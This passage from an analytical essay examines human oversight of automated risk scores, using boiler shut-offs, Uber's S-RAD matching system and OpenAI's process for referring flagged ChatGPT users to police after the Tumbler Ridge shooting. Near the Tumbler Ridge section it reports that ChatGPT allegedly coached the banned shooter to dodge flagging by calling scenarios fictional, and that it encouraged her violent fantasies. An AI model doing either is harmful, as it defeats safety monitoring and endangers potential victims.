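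Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same household. Imai and colleagues can estimate how well a policy works on average, but only by assuming that the losses from the two outcomes can be added together and that they have seen everything the decision-makers saw. They did not build a triage score for any setting. For a harm as rare as a boiler death, the firm would have to estimate the effect of a shut-off from engineering and medical knowledge instead.

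### What the reviewer needs

At a wage of 50 an hour, a review costing 25 takes half an hour. The reviewer's error rates of 10% and 5% apply to reviews of that length, so a firm that cuts them to a minute can't keep using those rates. The doctors at Cigna who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim could have added little to the program's result, however skilled they were. The radiologists' decline within one morning suggests limiting the length of a session as well as the number of cases.

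The reviewer needs information that the model lacks. Otherwise she will only repeat its work, less consistently. In the trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, Utah judges made their first bail decisions without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. They had a file containing the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they looked up, along with the risk score in some cases. A judge with so little information is unlikely to find a broken-leg fact. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who tended not to follow miscalculated scores, had other information about the families. The boiler reviewer needs the raw sensor readings, the service history and a telephone.

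A reviewer has authority only if the system lets her change the result and she can do so without risking her job. The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so overrides can be checked and still be useful. But if she has to justify every disagreement with the model and never an agreement, she has a good reason to agree. The firm could let her shut off any boiler on her own but require a second opinion before she leaves on one that the model would have shut off, because leaving a dangerous boiler on is a worse mistake than shutting off a safe one.

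Recording her own judgement before she sees the score may keep the score from influencing it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for doctors to work with an AI on diagnosis, lists automation bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees) among the problems that designers of such workflows should consider. But this means she starts without useful evidence, so she should see the score afterwards and be free to change her mind. She will still know something about the score beforehand, because the firm only sends her boilers whose scores fall within a certain range. The firm can test whether the method helps by using it for a random half of its cases. Even if it doesn't make her more accurate, the firm gets a record of what she would have decided alone, which it needs to tell whether she is adding anything.

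Written reasons let other people check the reviewer's decisions, and let the firm see which facts keep recurring and may belong in the model. Each reason should name the fact that decided the case, such as "caller says alarm sounding". Choosing from a menu of standard reasons is quicker, but a tired reviewer can pick the first item every time.

The firm can measure her accuracy only by planting test cases, which are files on boilers that engineers have already found to be dangerous or safe. If she catches all 29 of 29 dangerous boilers, the firm can be about 95% confident that she misses fewer than 10% of them in general. If the boilers she normally sees have an average risk of 1 in 10,000, she would have to review about 290,000 to see 29 dangerous ones. With planted files, she can see that many in a few weeks.

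Test cases planted among a reviewer's real files should be as hard as the real ones and appear throughout the shift, because easy ones can miss a drop in accuracy. Mou and colleagues found nine picture labellers who passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Planted files should also be few, since a reviewer who finds a danger every hour may start to expect one and shut off more safe boilers.

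### Decisions too fast for review

The Munich planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each one. Even several seconds may be too few for a safety driver in a test car, who has to notice the danger, understand what the car is about to do and take over, after hours in which nothing has happened. The time she needs to do all of that should be measured with real staff at the end of a shift and compared with the time until the harm. If the harm usually comes first, a firm that relies on her to prevent it is using her as someone to blame.

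In such cases, people have to put their judgement into the rule beforehand. They can set the limit on risk and the weights, as was attempted in the Munich survey, and argue about invented cases before any real one occurs. They can go through recorded near misses, decide what the program should have done and test whether a changed rule would do it. They can also change the rule after an accident. They have more time to think than any reviewer, but they have to think about types of case, so they will miss unusual facts about particular cases.

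Slower systems also need such a rule for cases where the reviewer doesn't answer. If a boiler's carbon monoxide reading is rising fast, the valve should close without waiting for anyone. For an ordinary case in the queue, the firm has to decide in advance what happens after, say, thirty minutes without an answer. If it decides nothing, the boiler stays on, and the danger will be greatest on the busiest nights, when reviewers take longest to answer.

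### When review has become a formality

A high rate of agreement with the model proves little, although it is the sign people usually look for. Nearly all the boilers in the review range are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would leave almost all of them on. If the model recommends leaving on those with a risk below 1 in 10,000, she will agree with it about nearly every one. A low rate of agreement isn't reassuring either, because deciding by coin toss could also produce one.

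If records show that a reviewer closes files faster than anyone could read them, never phones a household, or gives the same reason for every decision, she probably isn't reviewing much. The Amsterdam appeal court looked for this kind of evidence when it asked whether Uber's staff had ever contacted the drivers. But a firm that knows which records an inspector will ask for can produce long sessions and varied reasons without making better decisions.

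A test that is harder to fake changes the score and leaves the evidence alone. The firm plants a hundred files of dangerous boilers, giving a random half a low score and the rest a high score. If the reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous boilers with either score, she is judging the boilers. If she catches 90% of those with a high score and 30% of those with a low one, she is mostly relying on the score, and will miss the dangerous boilers that the model scores too low, which are the errors she is there to catch. The firm can run the same test in reverse with safe boilers.

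A reviewer who fails may only need more time or better information, which the firm can give her before testing her again. If she still follows the score, the firm should treat the decision as automated. It would then have to set the limits without relying on her to catch mistakes, and people affected by its decisions could claim the protections European law provides for automated decisions.

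## Ride-hailing: a risk score for every trip

Uber uses a program called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD) to score possible pairings of drivers and passengers for the risk of sexual assault. The scores help Uber decide which driver to send. The harm is grave and very rare, as it is with the boilers. Unlike the boiler firm, though, Uber can often send a different driver.

Much of what the public knows about S-RAD comes from lawsuits that thousands of passengers have brought against Uber. Steel's *Uber’s Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (2025), an investigation for the *New York Times*, drew on sealed court records, internal documents and interviews with employees. A judge later saw "little room for doubt" that someone had improperly disclosed sealed filings in connection with the article, according to Uber's *Defendants’ Motion for (1) Postponement of First Bellwether Trial and Related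 Relief* (2025). Uber complains that its critics take old internal messages out of context. Readers of the article see only short extracts, which limits what they can safely infer.

### What the score uses

In 2016 Uber's data scientists reported that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 presentation described a model with 43 predictors, including feedback about a "creepy driver", earlier safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup. According to Uber's documents, attacks typically happen late at night and at weekends, after a pickup near a bar, and the offenders are mostly men with low ratings and previous complaints of sexual misconduct.

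By 2022 Uber was using S-RAD across the United States. The matching system combines S-RAD's scores with distance and the number of drivers and passengers nearby. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, gives an example in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025): if a brand-new passenger asks for a late-night trip in an area known for nightlife, the system may favour experienced drivers with a good record on such trips.

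Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent* reports from a January 2026 trial in Phoenix that scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect the location, the time of day and how much a driver seeks work at night and on weekends. Drivers who prefer those hours score as riskier because they may be looking for vulnerable passengers. A man who drives at night because he has a day job is scored as riskier too. The Intercept (2021) reported similar concerns from experts, who thought a 2019 Uber patent for scoring safety risks showed how dangerous such systems can be in practice.

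Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score does not consider the driver's gender or past complaints against him. If so, it omits two of the factors that Uber's documents associate with most attacks. Uber can act on complaints in other ways, and Nilles says it bans people after multiple reports. But Steel found, in *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*, that many drivers with records of complaints kept working until passengers accused them of serious assaults.

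Wong also said that it would be misleading to read the score as a probability. A score of 0.81 doesn't mean an 81% chance of assault. Uber can use the scores to choose the safer of two drivers, but it can't use them to apply a break-even threshold unless it knows how often trips with a given score end in assault. Uber does have thresholds at which it could block a trip, and it varies them by city and time of day. If it relaxes them late at night to keep enough cars available, passengers get less protection when the danger is greatest.

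### What 15% could mean

Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018. An internal report found that it "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on Uber's basic service, and a presentation a few months later called it potentially the most effective way to prevent them. The 15% is hard to interpret without knowing the share of trips the system flagged. A program that flagged 15% of all trips at random would also flag about 15% of the trips with an assault.

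Nilles puts the most serious assault reports at 1 in 5 million trips. If, purely for illustration, the riskiest 1% of trips were flagged and accounted for 15% of these reports, a flagged trip would carry fifteen times the average risk, or about 1 in 333,000.

Uber counted 6.3 billion trips in the United States from 2017 to 2022. At these rates, 63 million of them would have been high-risk, and 189 of those would have led to a report of one of the most serious kinds of assault. Blocking all the high-risk trips would have turned away about 29,000 passengers a day and prevented at most one of these assaults every twelve days. The other 85% of the assaults would still have happened.

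The result changes a great deal with the kind of report one counts. The table assumes the same fifteenfold concentration each time.

| Reports counted, 2017–2022 | Number | Average trip | Flagged trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most serious | about 1,260 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| The five serious categories that Uber publishes | 12,522 | 1 in 503,000 | 1 in 33,500 |
| All sexual assault and misconduct | 400,181 | 1 in 15,700 | 1 in 1,050 |

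Nilles told Steel that about 75% of the reports in the last row were "less serious", such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. She added that Uber hadn't audited them and that some people make false reports to get a refund. But Uber employees have acknowledged that many incidents probably go unreported.

Even if each flagged trip carried a risk of 1 in 333,000, someone who took two a week would face a risk of about 1 in 3,200 a year. This yearly risk is the one to compare with a cap on individual risk.

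At the Phoenix trial, a lawyer for the plaintiff suggested that blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults. That would be a much larger benefit, but Uber would have to refuse one trip in ten, and the blocked trips would be only five times as dangerous as the average. How concentrated the risk really is may become clearer as the lawsuits continue. The court has asked Uber about preserving S-RAD data, and the parties agreed in May to give Uber more time to answer (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stipulation re Extension of Time for Uber to Respond to Court Inquiry*, 2026).

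### Uber's defence

Nilles says that S-RAD can reduce incidents overall but can't reliably predict whether a particular trip will lead to one, because serious incidents are so rare and people are unpredictable. The illustration supports her, since only about one in 333,000 flagged trips would lead to a report of the most serious kind.

But a precaution can be worthwhile even when the prediction behind it is unreliable, as with the boiler firm's shut-offs. The rarity of assaults is a good reason to avoid a burdensome precaution, such as refusing someone a ride home, but not to avoid a five-minute wait for another driver.

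Nilles also credits S-RAD with a 10% cut in the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports since its launch, as part of a 44% fall between 2017 and 2022. These are Uber's own figures, and she doesn't explain what the company compared to get the 10%. The two figures may also count different things, since elsewhere she applies the 44% only to serious assaults. If the 10% is right, it is a substantial achievement, because blocking the riskiest 1% of trips in the illustration would prevent at most 15% of assaults, and better matching doesn't leave anyone without a ride.

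She argues against blocking because refusing all late-night requests from bars, for example, would strand many people and encourage them to drive drunk or walk home unsafely. In the illustration, blocking would do more harm than good if more than 1 in 333,000 of the people refused a ride came to comparable harm some other way. The rate could easily be higher than that among people who are drunk and far from home.

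A death in California shows how dangerous it can be to lose a ride. In August 2023 an Uber driver stopped beside a freeway, argued about a cleaning fee with a passenger who had been sick, and ordered her and her friend out. The friend, Emily Normandin-Parker, who was drunk, wandered into traffic and died. An arbitrator awarded her parents $40 million in July 2026 and held Uber liable along with the driver, as Outlook India's *Woman Killed After Driver Left Her On Freeway* reports. The case supports Nilles only in part, because a blocked request would usually leave someone in a safer place than the edge of a freeway.

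Her example is also broader than it needs to be. Uber could refuse to pair a passenger with a particular driver and still offer the passenger a ride, as long as another driver was close enough.

### A tolerable level of risk

Steel quotes a 2024 internal document that found the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Critics can fairly say that Uber knew which trips were more dangerous and let them go ahead. Nilles replies that a high-risk trip doesn't mean anyone faces an imminent threat. Any system that ranks trips by risk and rarely refuses one will dispatch some high-risk ones, so the finding doesn't show S-RAD malfunctioned. It matters more whether Uber could have made those trips safer at a reasonable price.

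Steel's evidence on that is more damaging. Uber's employees concluded in 2017 that cheap cameras in cars were feasible and would probably reduce misconduct. The company didn't require them, largely because that would have meant treating its drivers more like employees. Nilles says practical problems and privacy mattered as much. Uber also found that pairing women passengers with women drivers made trips much safer for both. It introduced a version of this pairing in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but announced American tests only in July 2025, after years of worry about political criticism and discrimination lawsuits.

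A brainstorming document from 2021 said Uber's goal was to "protect the company and set the tolerable risk level for our operations". Nilles later told Steel that there is no tolerable level of sexual assault. That is hard to dispute as a moral statement, but it can't be literally true of the company's policy, because Uber arranges more than a billion trips a month worldwide, knows that some will end in assault, and keeps operating. Any ride-hailing company has to accept some risk, but the 2021 document is worrying because it sets the level to protect the company, when passengers bear the risk.

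### The Arizona verdict

In November 2023 Jaylynn Dean, who was 19 and drunk, ordered an Uber to her hotel in Tempe, Arizona. She said the driver stopped in a dark parking lot and raped her. S-RAD had scored her pairing with the driver at 0.81, above the late-night average for the Phoenix area. According to The Star's *Uber found liable in rape by driver* (2026), Uber had flagged the ride as higher risk moments before he picked her up, but never warned her. Uber argued in court that she had consented, though the driver admitted in his deposition that she could not have.

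On 5 February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix ordered Uber to pay Dean $8.5 million in compensation. It found Uber liable only under *apparent agency*, which makes a company responsible for someone a customer reasonably believes is acting for it. The jury rejected her claims of negligence and defective design and awarded no punitive damages. Courthouse News' *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver* quotes a juror who said they didn't think the company was negligent because the driver had shown no obvious red flags when Uber took him on.

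The jury therefore did not find that Uber should have blocked the trip or warned Dean. Under apparent agency, Uber would have been just as liable if the score had been 0.1. The design claim wasn't about blocking either, since Judge Charles Breyer had already dismissed the claim that Uber's app was defective for not blocking risky pairings. He reasoned that this claim concerned a service rather than a product (Top Class Actions, 2025).

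In March, Uber asked Breyer to throw out the award, arguing that Arizona law doesn't allow this kind of liability (Kang, 2026, *Uber Says $8.5M Bellwether Sex Assault Verdict Can't Stand*). In late April, it still said it would appeal.

Other cases have gone differently. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found Uber negligent but decided that its negligence wasn't a substantial factor in the assault (Brown, 2026, *Uber’s Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims*). In April 2026 a North Carolina jury awarded $5,000 to a woman whose driver had grabbed her thigh. Before that trial, Breyer had ruled that Uber had a duty to transport its passengers safely and couldn't pass that duty on to its drivers. Uber settled the next federal test case just before opening statements, as *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* (Varona, 2026) reported on 2 October.

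### Between blocking and silence

Suppose we use the $8.5 million award as the cost of a missed harm. The figure is rough, since the jurors apparently reached it by cutting Dean's request for $24 million to about a third. The expected harm on a flagged trip in the illustration is then about $25.50. Leaving a drunk passenger outside a bar at one in the morning could easily do more harm than that, given the danger of the journey home.

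Sending a different driver is much easier to justify. If another driver would halve the risk, the switch would prevent about $12.75 of expected harm on a flagged trip, which seems worth five more minutes of waiting. On an average trip, it would prevent only 85 cents' worth. Uber should therefore accept longer waits for the riskiest pairings but not for every trip.

*Rematching* has two limits. There may be no better driver nearby, especially late at night, and the driver the system passes over will probably pick up somebody else. Sending him to a sober passenger reduces the total risk if he is dangerous mainly to drunk ones. But if he is dangerous to everyone, rematching only moves the risk to another passenger, and Uber should stop giving him work.

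*Warning the rider* would let her decide for herself. Wong testified that giving passengers their scores wouldn't be practical, and a passenger would learn little from a bare 0.81. In the illustration, Uber would send 333,000 warnings for each of the most serious assaults, and most passengers would soon ignore them. A more useful message would offer an alternative, such as a different driver in six minutes. Even then, a very drunk passenger may be unable to weigh the choice.

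General information about when and where assaults happen would reach people while they were still sober and planning their evening. Uber left day and time patterns out of its safety reports. Nilles says it didn't want to push people into driving drunk or walking home, but an internal presentation also included a warning about "less users in high peak times". The concern about drunk driving and walking home deserves weight, but the possible loss of users doesn't justify keeping passengers uninformed.

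The law hasn't required such a warning in Uber's advertising. In *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025), Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed claims that slogans such as "Don't drink and drive, call an Uber" misled women by omitting the risk of assault. He thought a reasonable person would read them only as advice not to drive drunk. But he allowed a claim that Uber misled passengers by showing a driver's name, photo and rating without his history of misconduct.

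A decision made during a trip can use evidence that doesn't exist when Uber assigns the driver. In December 2023 a drunk woman in Houston ordered a trip that should have taken 22 minutes. The car left its route twice and stopped for eight minutes near a gas station, so Uber sent her an automated message. The car then stopped near a motel. Uber sent another message at 9:35 p.m. and made an automated call four minutes later. She answered none of the three. The driver marked the trip complete at 2:01 a.m., and she later reported that he had raped her. He already had two complaints of inappropriate comments. Uber noted in its investigation that the three unanswered attempts could have been a sign that something was wrong.

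Dean didn't see the automated message that Uber sent her either. A passenger who is unconscious or under attack can't answer, so a system that only tries to contact her is likely to fail when she most needs help. After the second or third failed attempt, an employee could ring the driver, check his record and, if the car was still outside the motel, call the police.

The staffing needn't be large. Uber averaged about 2.9 million trips a day in the United States from 2017 to 2022. If one trip in 10,000 led to three unanswered attempts (an invented figure), employees would have about 290 cases a day. At ten minutes each, those cases would fill about six eight-hour shifts a day.

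Some assaults would be over before anyone called, and the call would sometimes interrupt an innocent driver whose passenger had fallen asleep. Uber already lets passengers connect to a live agent from the security company ADT throughout a trip, but they have to ask for it.

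## Chat services: when a flagged conversation is reported

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, monitors its users' conversations for signs that someone may get hurt. If it finds them, it can close the account, or break the user's confidence and alert her family or the police. Uber can respond to a risk without telling anyone, by sending another driver, but OpenAI has no similar option.

### From a flag to a report

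OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts with software. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan what people write and how they behave, and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user (who may appeal) or pass it on for a deeper investigation.

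Investigators use structured criteria to assess the risk in these more serious cases, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

This is a model with deferral, so nobody reads a conversation that the software does not flag. Each stage also limits how many cases reach the next. Suppose the software flags 80% of the users who will go on to attack someone, staff send 80% of those for investigation, and investigators report half of the cases they receive. The police then hear about 32% of the attackers. Even if investigators reported every case they received, the police would hear about only 64%.

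The software has to be selective because so many people say worrying things. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. That is 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Spending ten minutes on each person's conversations would take nearly 300 full-time reviewers, and hardly any of those users are likely to be planning violence.

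OpenAI treats self-harm differently from threats to others. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it wanted to respect people's privacy in such personal conversations. ChatGPT directed these users to crisis lines instead. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* later described a move towards real-world intervention for minors, but it was unclear when OpenAI might notify the authorities.

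### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected her account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban her and whether to tell the police. They banned her, but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral to the police. OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account when her name became public after the killings.

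According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI said it had identified the first account for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It contacted them only after the attack. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the police confirmed this contact.

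The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* recounts other details, which come from unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*. About a dozen employees discussed her descriptions of gun violence, and some urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

The lawsuits make further allegations, which nobody has yet proved in court. Victims and their families filed seven cases in April, and more followed in September. They allege that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended a referral, and that company leaders vetoed it to protect OpenAI's reputation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer.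 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and says the people who make such decisions do prioritise safety.

British Columbia also sued. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the province's complaint, which alleges that the reviewers thought she posed a credible risk, but leaders applied a "higher threshold" that required the threat to be credible and imminent. The suits also allege that ChatGPT encouraged her violent fantasies. OpenAI could be at fault for either this or the failure to report her without being at fault for both.

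Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a public letter for not alerting the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if the company discovered it today.

### What the threshold decided

By OpenAI's account, people reviewed this case and knew it was serious enough for a ban. They didn't miss it because they were rushed or because the software gave it a low score. If O'Leary is right that the company would now refer the same account, changing the criteria was enough to reverse the result. That supports the view that the outcome depended on the threshold, even though people applied it.

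A weakness of her evidence is that she wrote sixteen days after the killings, when it would have been almost impossible to say that OpenAI still wouldn't have called the police. A fairer test would be to give the June 2025 conversations, mixed in with similar ones, to reviewers who don't recognise them, and ask which they would refer under each set of criteria.

OpenAI may have applied its old threshold correctly, since the attack came eight months after the ban and so, on an ordinary reading, wasn't imminent in June. The break-even formula depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The date matters only indirectly, for instance because a person has longer to change her mind or because police can do less about a vague future threat.

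Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes most sense for someone who can keep watching, as a doctor or a teacher might. By closing the account, OpenAI gave up its best chance of seeing the danger grow, and it then failed to notice the second account. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports, citing the magazine *Mother Jones*, that ChatGPT told the shooter on that second account how to avoid being flagged again by describing situations as fictional or hypothetical. If so, after the ban she could still use the service and knew more about how to avoid its monitoring.

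A firm that changes its threshold should also review its old cases. O'Leary said that OpenAI had been changing its referral protocol for several months, so at least some of that work apparently began before the shooting. She didn't mention any search through accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for one in March. He wanted the company to go back through every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP.

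None of this shows that a referral would have saved anyone. Police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health. A report from OpenAI would have given them new information, but nobody knows what they would have done with it.

### From 15 a year to 200 a quarter

OpenAI's staff disagreed about the threshold well before the killings. Mint relays a *Wall Street Journal* account of a meeting in the summer of 2025, where employees from several departments discussed roughly ten cases to decide when to call the police. The company typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year, and the investigations team wanted many more. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, wanted more privacy for users. OpenAI also argued that too many referrals could do harm, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

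Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI reported one of them, a Tennessee student who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. The other, in Texas, spent hours acting out a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and the employees who spoke to the newspaper knew of no violence by him since. That doesn't prove the leaders were right, because even a user with a 10% chance of attacking probably won't.

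On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in a post that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). At that rate it would make more than 800 a year, over 26 times the highest figure the *Journal* reported, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of case. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no way to check the number. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also points out the lack of a baseline.

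Even a reliable count of referrals wouldn't show whether the threshold is right. Suppose OpenAI bans 20,000 users for violence in a quarter and refers 200 of them to the police, and ten of the 20,000 will attack someone. (The 20,000 and the ten are invented.) The published figure would be 200 whether the referrals included all ten attackers or only one. Even if they included all ten, someone would still have to decide whether stopping them was worth 190 needless police visits.

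It is also hard to tell whether a police visit prevented an attack, just as the boiler firm can't tell whether a boiler it shut off would have killed anyone. OpenAI's post linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that helped, but the company chose them, so they can't be used to estimate how often referrals succeed.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency government requests for data, but it does not list referrals for violence. The emergency requests are separate from referrals because the authorities contact OpenAI. There were ten such requests in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one.

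Reviewers can usually tell whether an image shows child abuse by looking at it, whereas nobody can tell from a conversation whether the user will attack a school. The company can therefore measure how well it detects abusive images. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in OpenAI's early tests, a new image classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching roughly the same number of abusive ones.

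A better test of the referral threshold would follow a sample of users above and below it, with help from the police and strict protection for the data. This would take a long time because attacks are rare. In the meantime, OpenAI could publish how many cases reached investigators, how many of those it referred to the police, and how often the police thought a referral deserved action. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, should contain some data on how it handles such cases.

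### Telling a friend or a parent

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an option between a crisis line and the police for adults who may harm themselves. A ChatGPT user names one adult, such as a friend or a carer, who has a week to accept (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify her contact, and suggests ways she could start a conversation with that person herself. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case and aims to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI tells the contact in a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggests checking in with the user. The message contains no chat details or transcripts. OpenAI concedes that an alert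 may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

Breaking a confidence is much less objectionable when the user has agreed to it in advance. She chose who would be told, probably when she was calmer, and she can still change her mind. But the feature doesn't help people who never switch it on, and someone with nobody to name may be in more danger than most. A user who wants to avoid help could presumably also remove her contact as soon as the warning appears.

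Teenagers have less say over who is told. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may get an alert when the software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). A parent can lock up a gun or talk to the school, but in a case like Tumbler Ridge, the parent may also be in danger.

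Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested more than a dozen accounts with conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and found that parents often got alerts late or not at all. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may therefore have ended before alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The sample is small and the two sides disagree about how the test worked, but a delay of weeks would matter more than a small change in the threshold.

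### What each mistake costs

The table compares the kinds of report using the boiler firm's price of 5,000,000 for a death. The other costs are invented. Suppose, for simplicity, that each kind of report prevents a tenth of the deaths that would otherwise happen, and that its cost is the same whether or not the danger is real. OpenAI should then make a report when the chance of the harm exceeds the report's cost divided by a tenth of the loss.

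| Report | What a false alarm does | Cost of a report | What a missed harm is | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to a Trusted Contact | Causes an awkward call from someone the user chose | 200 | The user's death | 1 in 2,500 |
| Alert to a parent | Frightens the parent, and may stop the teenager confiding in anyone | 1,000 | The teenager's death | 1 in 500 |
| Police visit over self-harm | Brings officers to someone who may already be in distress | 20,000 | The user's death | 1 in 25 |
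| Police visit over a threat to one person | Frightens a family and puts the user under suspicion | 20,000 | Another person's death | 1 in 25 |
| Police visit over a threat to a school | The same | 20,000 | Eight deaths | 1 in 200 |

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the police prevented half of school attacks instead of a tenth, the last threshold would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. But "imminent and credible" surely means a higher chance than 1 in 200, so by this calculation the old criteria look too strict for a threatened mass shooting. The investigations team therefore had a good case for more referrals, even though most would be false alarms.

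The legal team could reply that the table leaves out the effect on everyone else. Suppose 100 million users each feel a loss worth 0.10 from knowing that staff may pass their conversations to the police. Together they lose 10 million, as much as two deaths. Someone who reasons by expected value has to count that loss, but under limited aggregation such small losses can't outweigh a life that is certain to be lost. Either side can accept the more serious worry that people thinking about violence will stop talking to ChatGPT and so never see its advice to get help.

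When the risk is self-harm, the user suffers from both false alarms and missed warnings, which is a good reason to let her decide beforehand who should be told, as Trusted Contact does. A police visit may also make a suicidal person's crisis worse, and if visits prevented fewer deaths than the table assumes, the threshold for sending police would rise above 1 in 25. OpenAI's decision not to send the police in these cases is easier to defend now that it offers a milder alternative, at least for adults who have signed up. When a user threatens others, the possible victims have agreed to nothing and may never have used ChatGPT, so the user's wish for privacy counts for less.

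OpenAI has staff review every Trusted Contact message before it goes out, which may be too cautious for the most urgent cases. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 25 and always spares the contact a false alarm, but the wait removes a tenth of the message's benefit. With the table's figures, sending the message at once is better when the user's risk is above about 1 in 290. The user can still get in touch with the contact during the wait, and ChatGPT has already encouraged her to do so.

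OpenAI has also announced milder responses to possible violence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. OpenAI can reasonably set a low threshold for these steps because they are easy to undo, but they don't warn anyone who might be in danger.

### What the law asks of a chat company

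Canadian ministers left a meeting with OpenAI in February disappointed, and the justice minister threatened new legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. That month Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the government to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots would still leave companies without guidance on what to do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

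OpenAI's privacy policy outside the United States and the EU already allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, as Tom's Hardware notes, but left the choice to OpenAI. A legal duty to report would remove some of that choice, but a badly designed one could make things worse. If a company can be punished for every missed attack and never for a needless police visit, it will report almost anyone, and users and their families will suffer. A law should require evidence about both missed attacks and needless reports.

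Lawsuits create similar pressure, since the families of people who died can sue over a missed harm. By September 2026 there were 37 American suits over Tumbler Ridge besides British Columbia's. In October the attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Chatbot makers have started to share guidance on one narrower problem. Kumari reports that OpenAI worked with Anthropic and Google to commission recommendations on how to respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse to an AI system.

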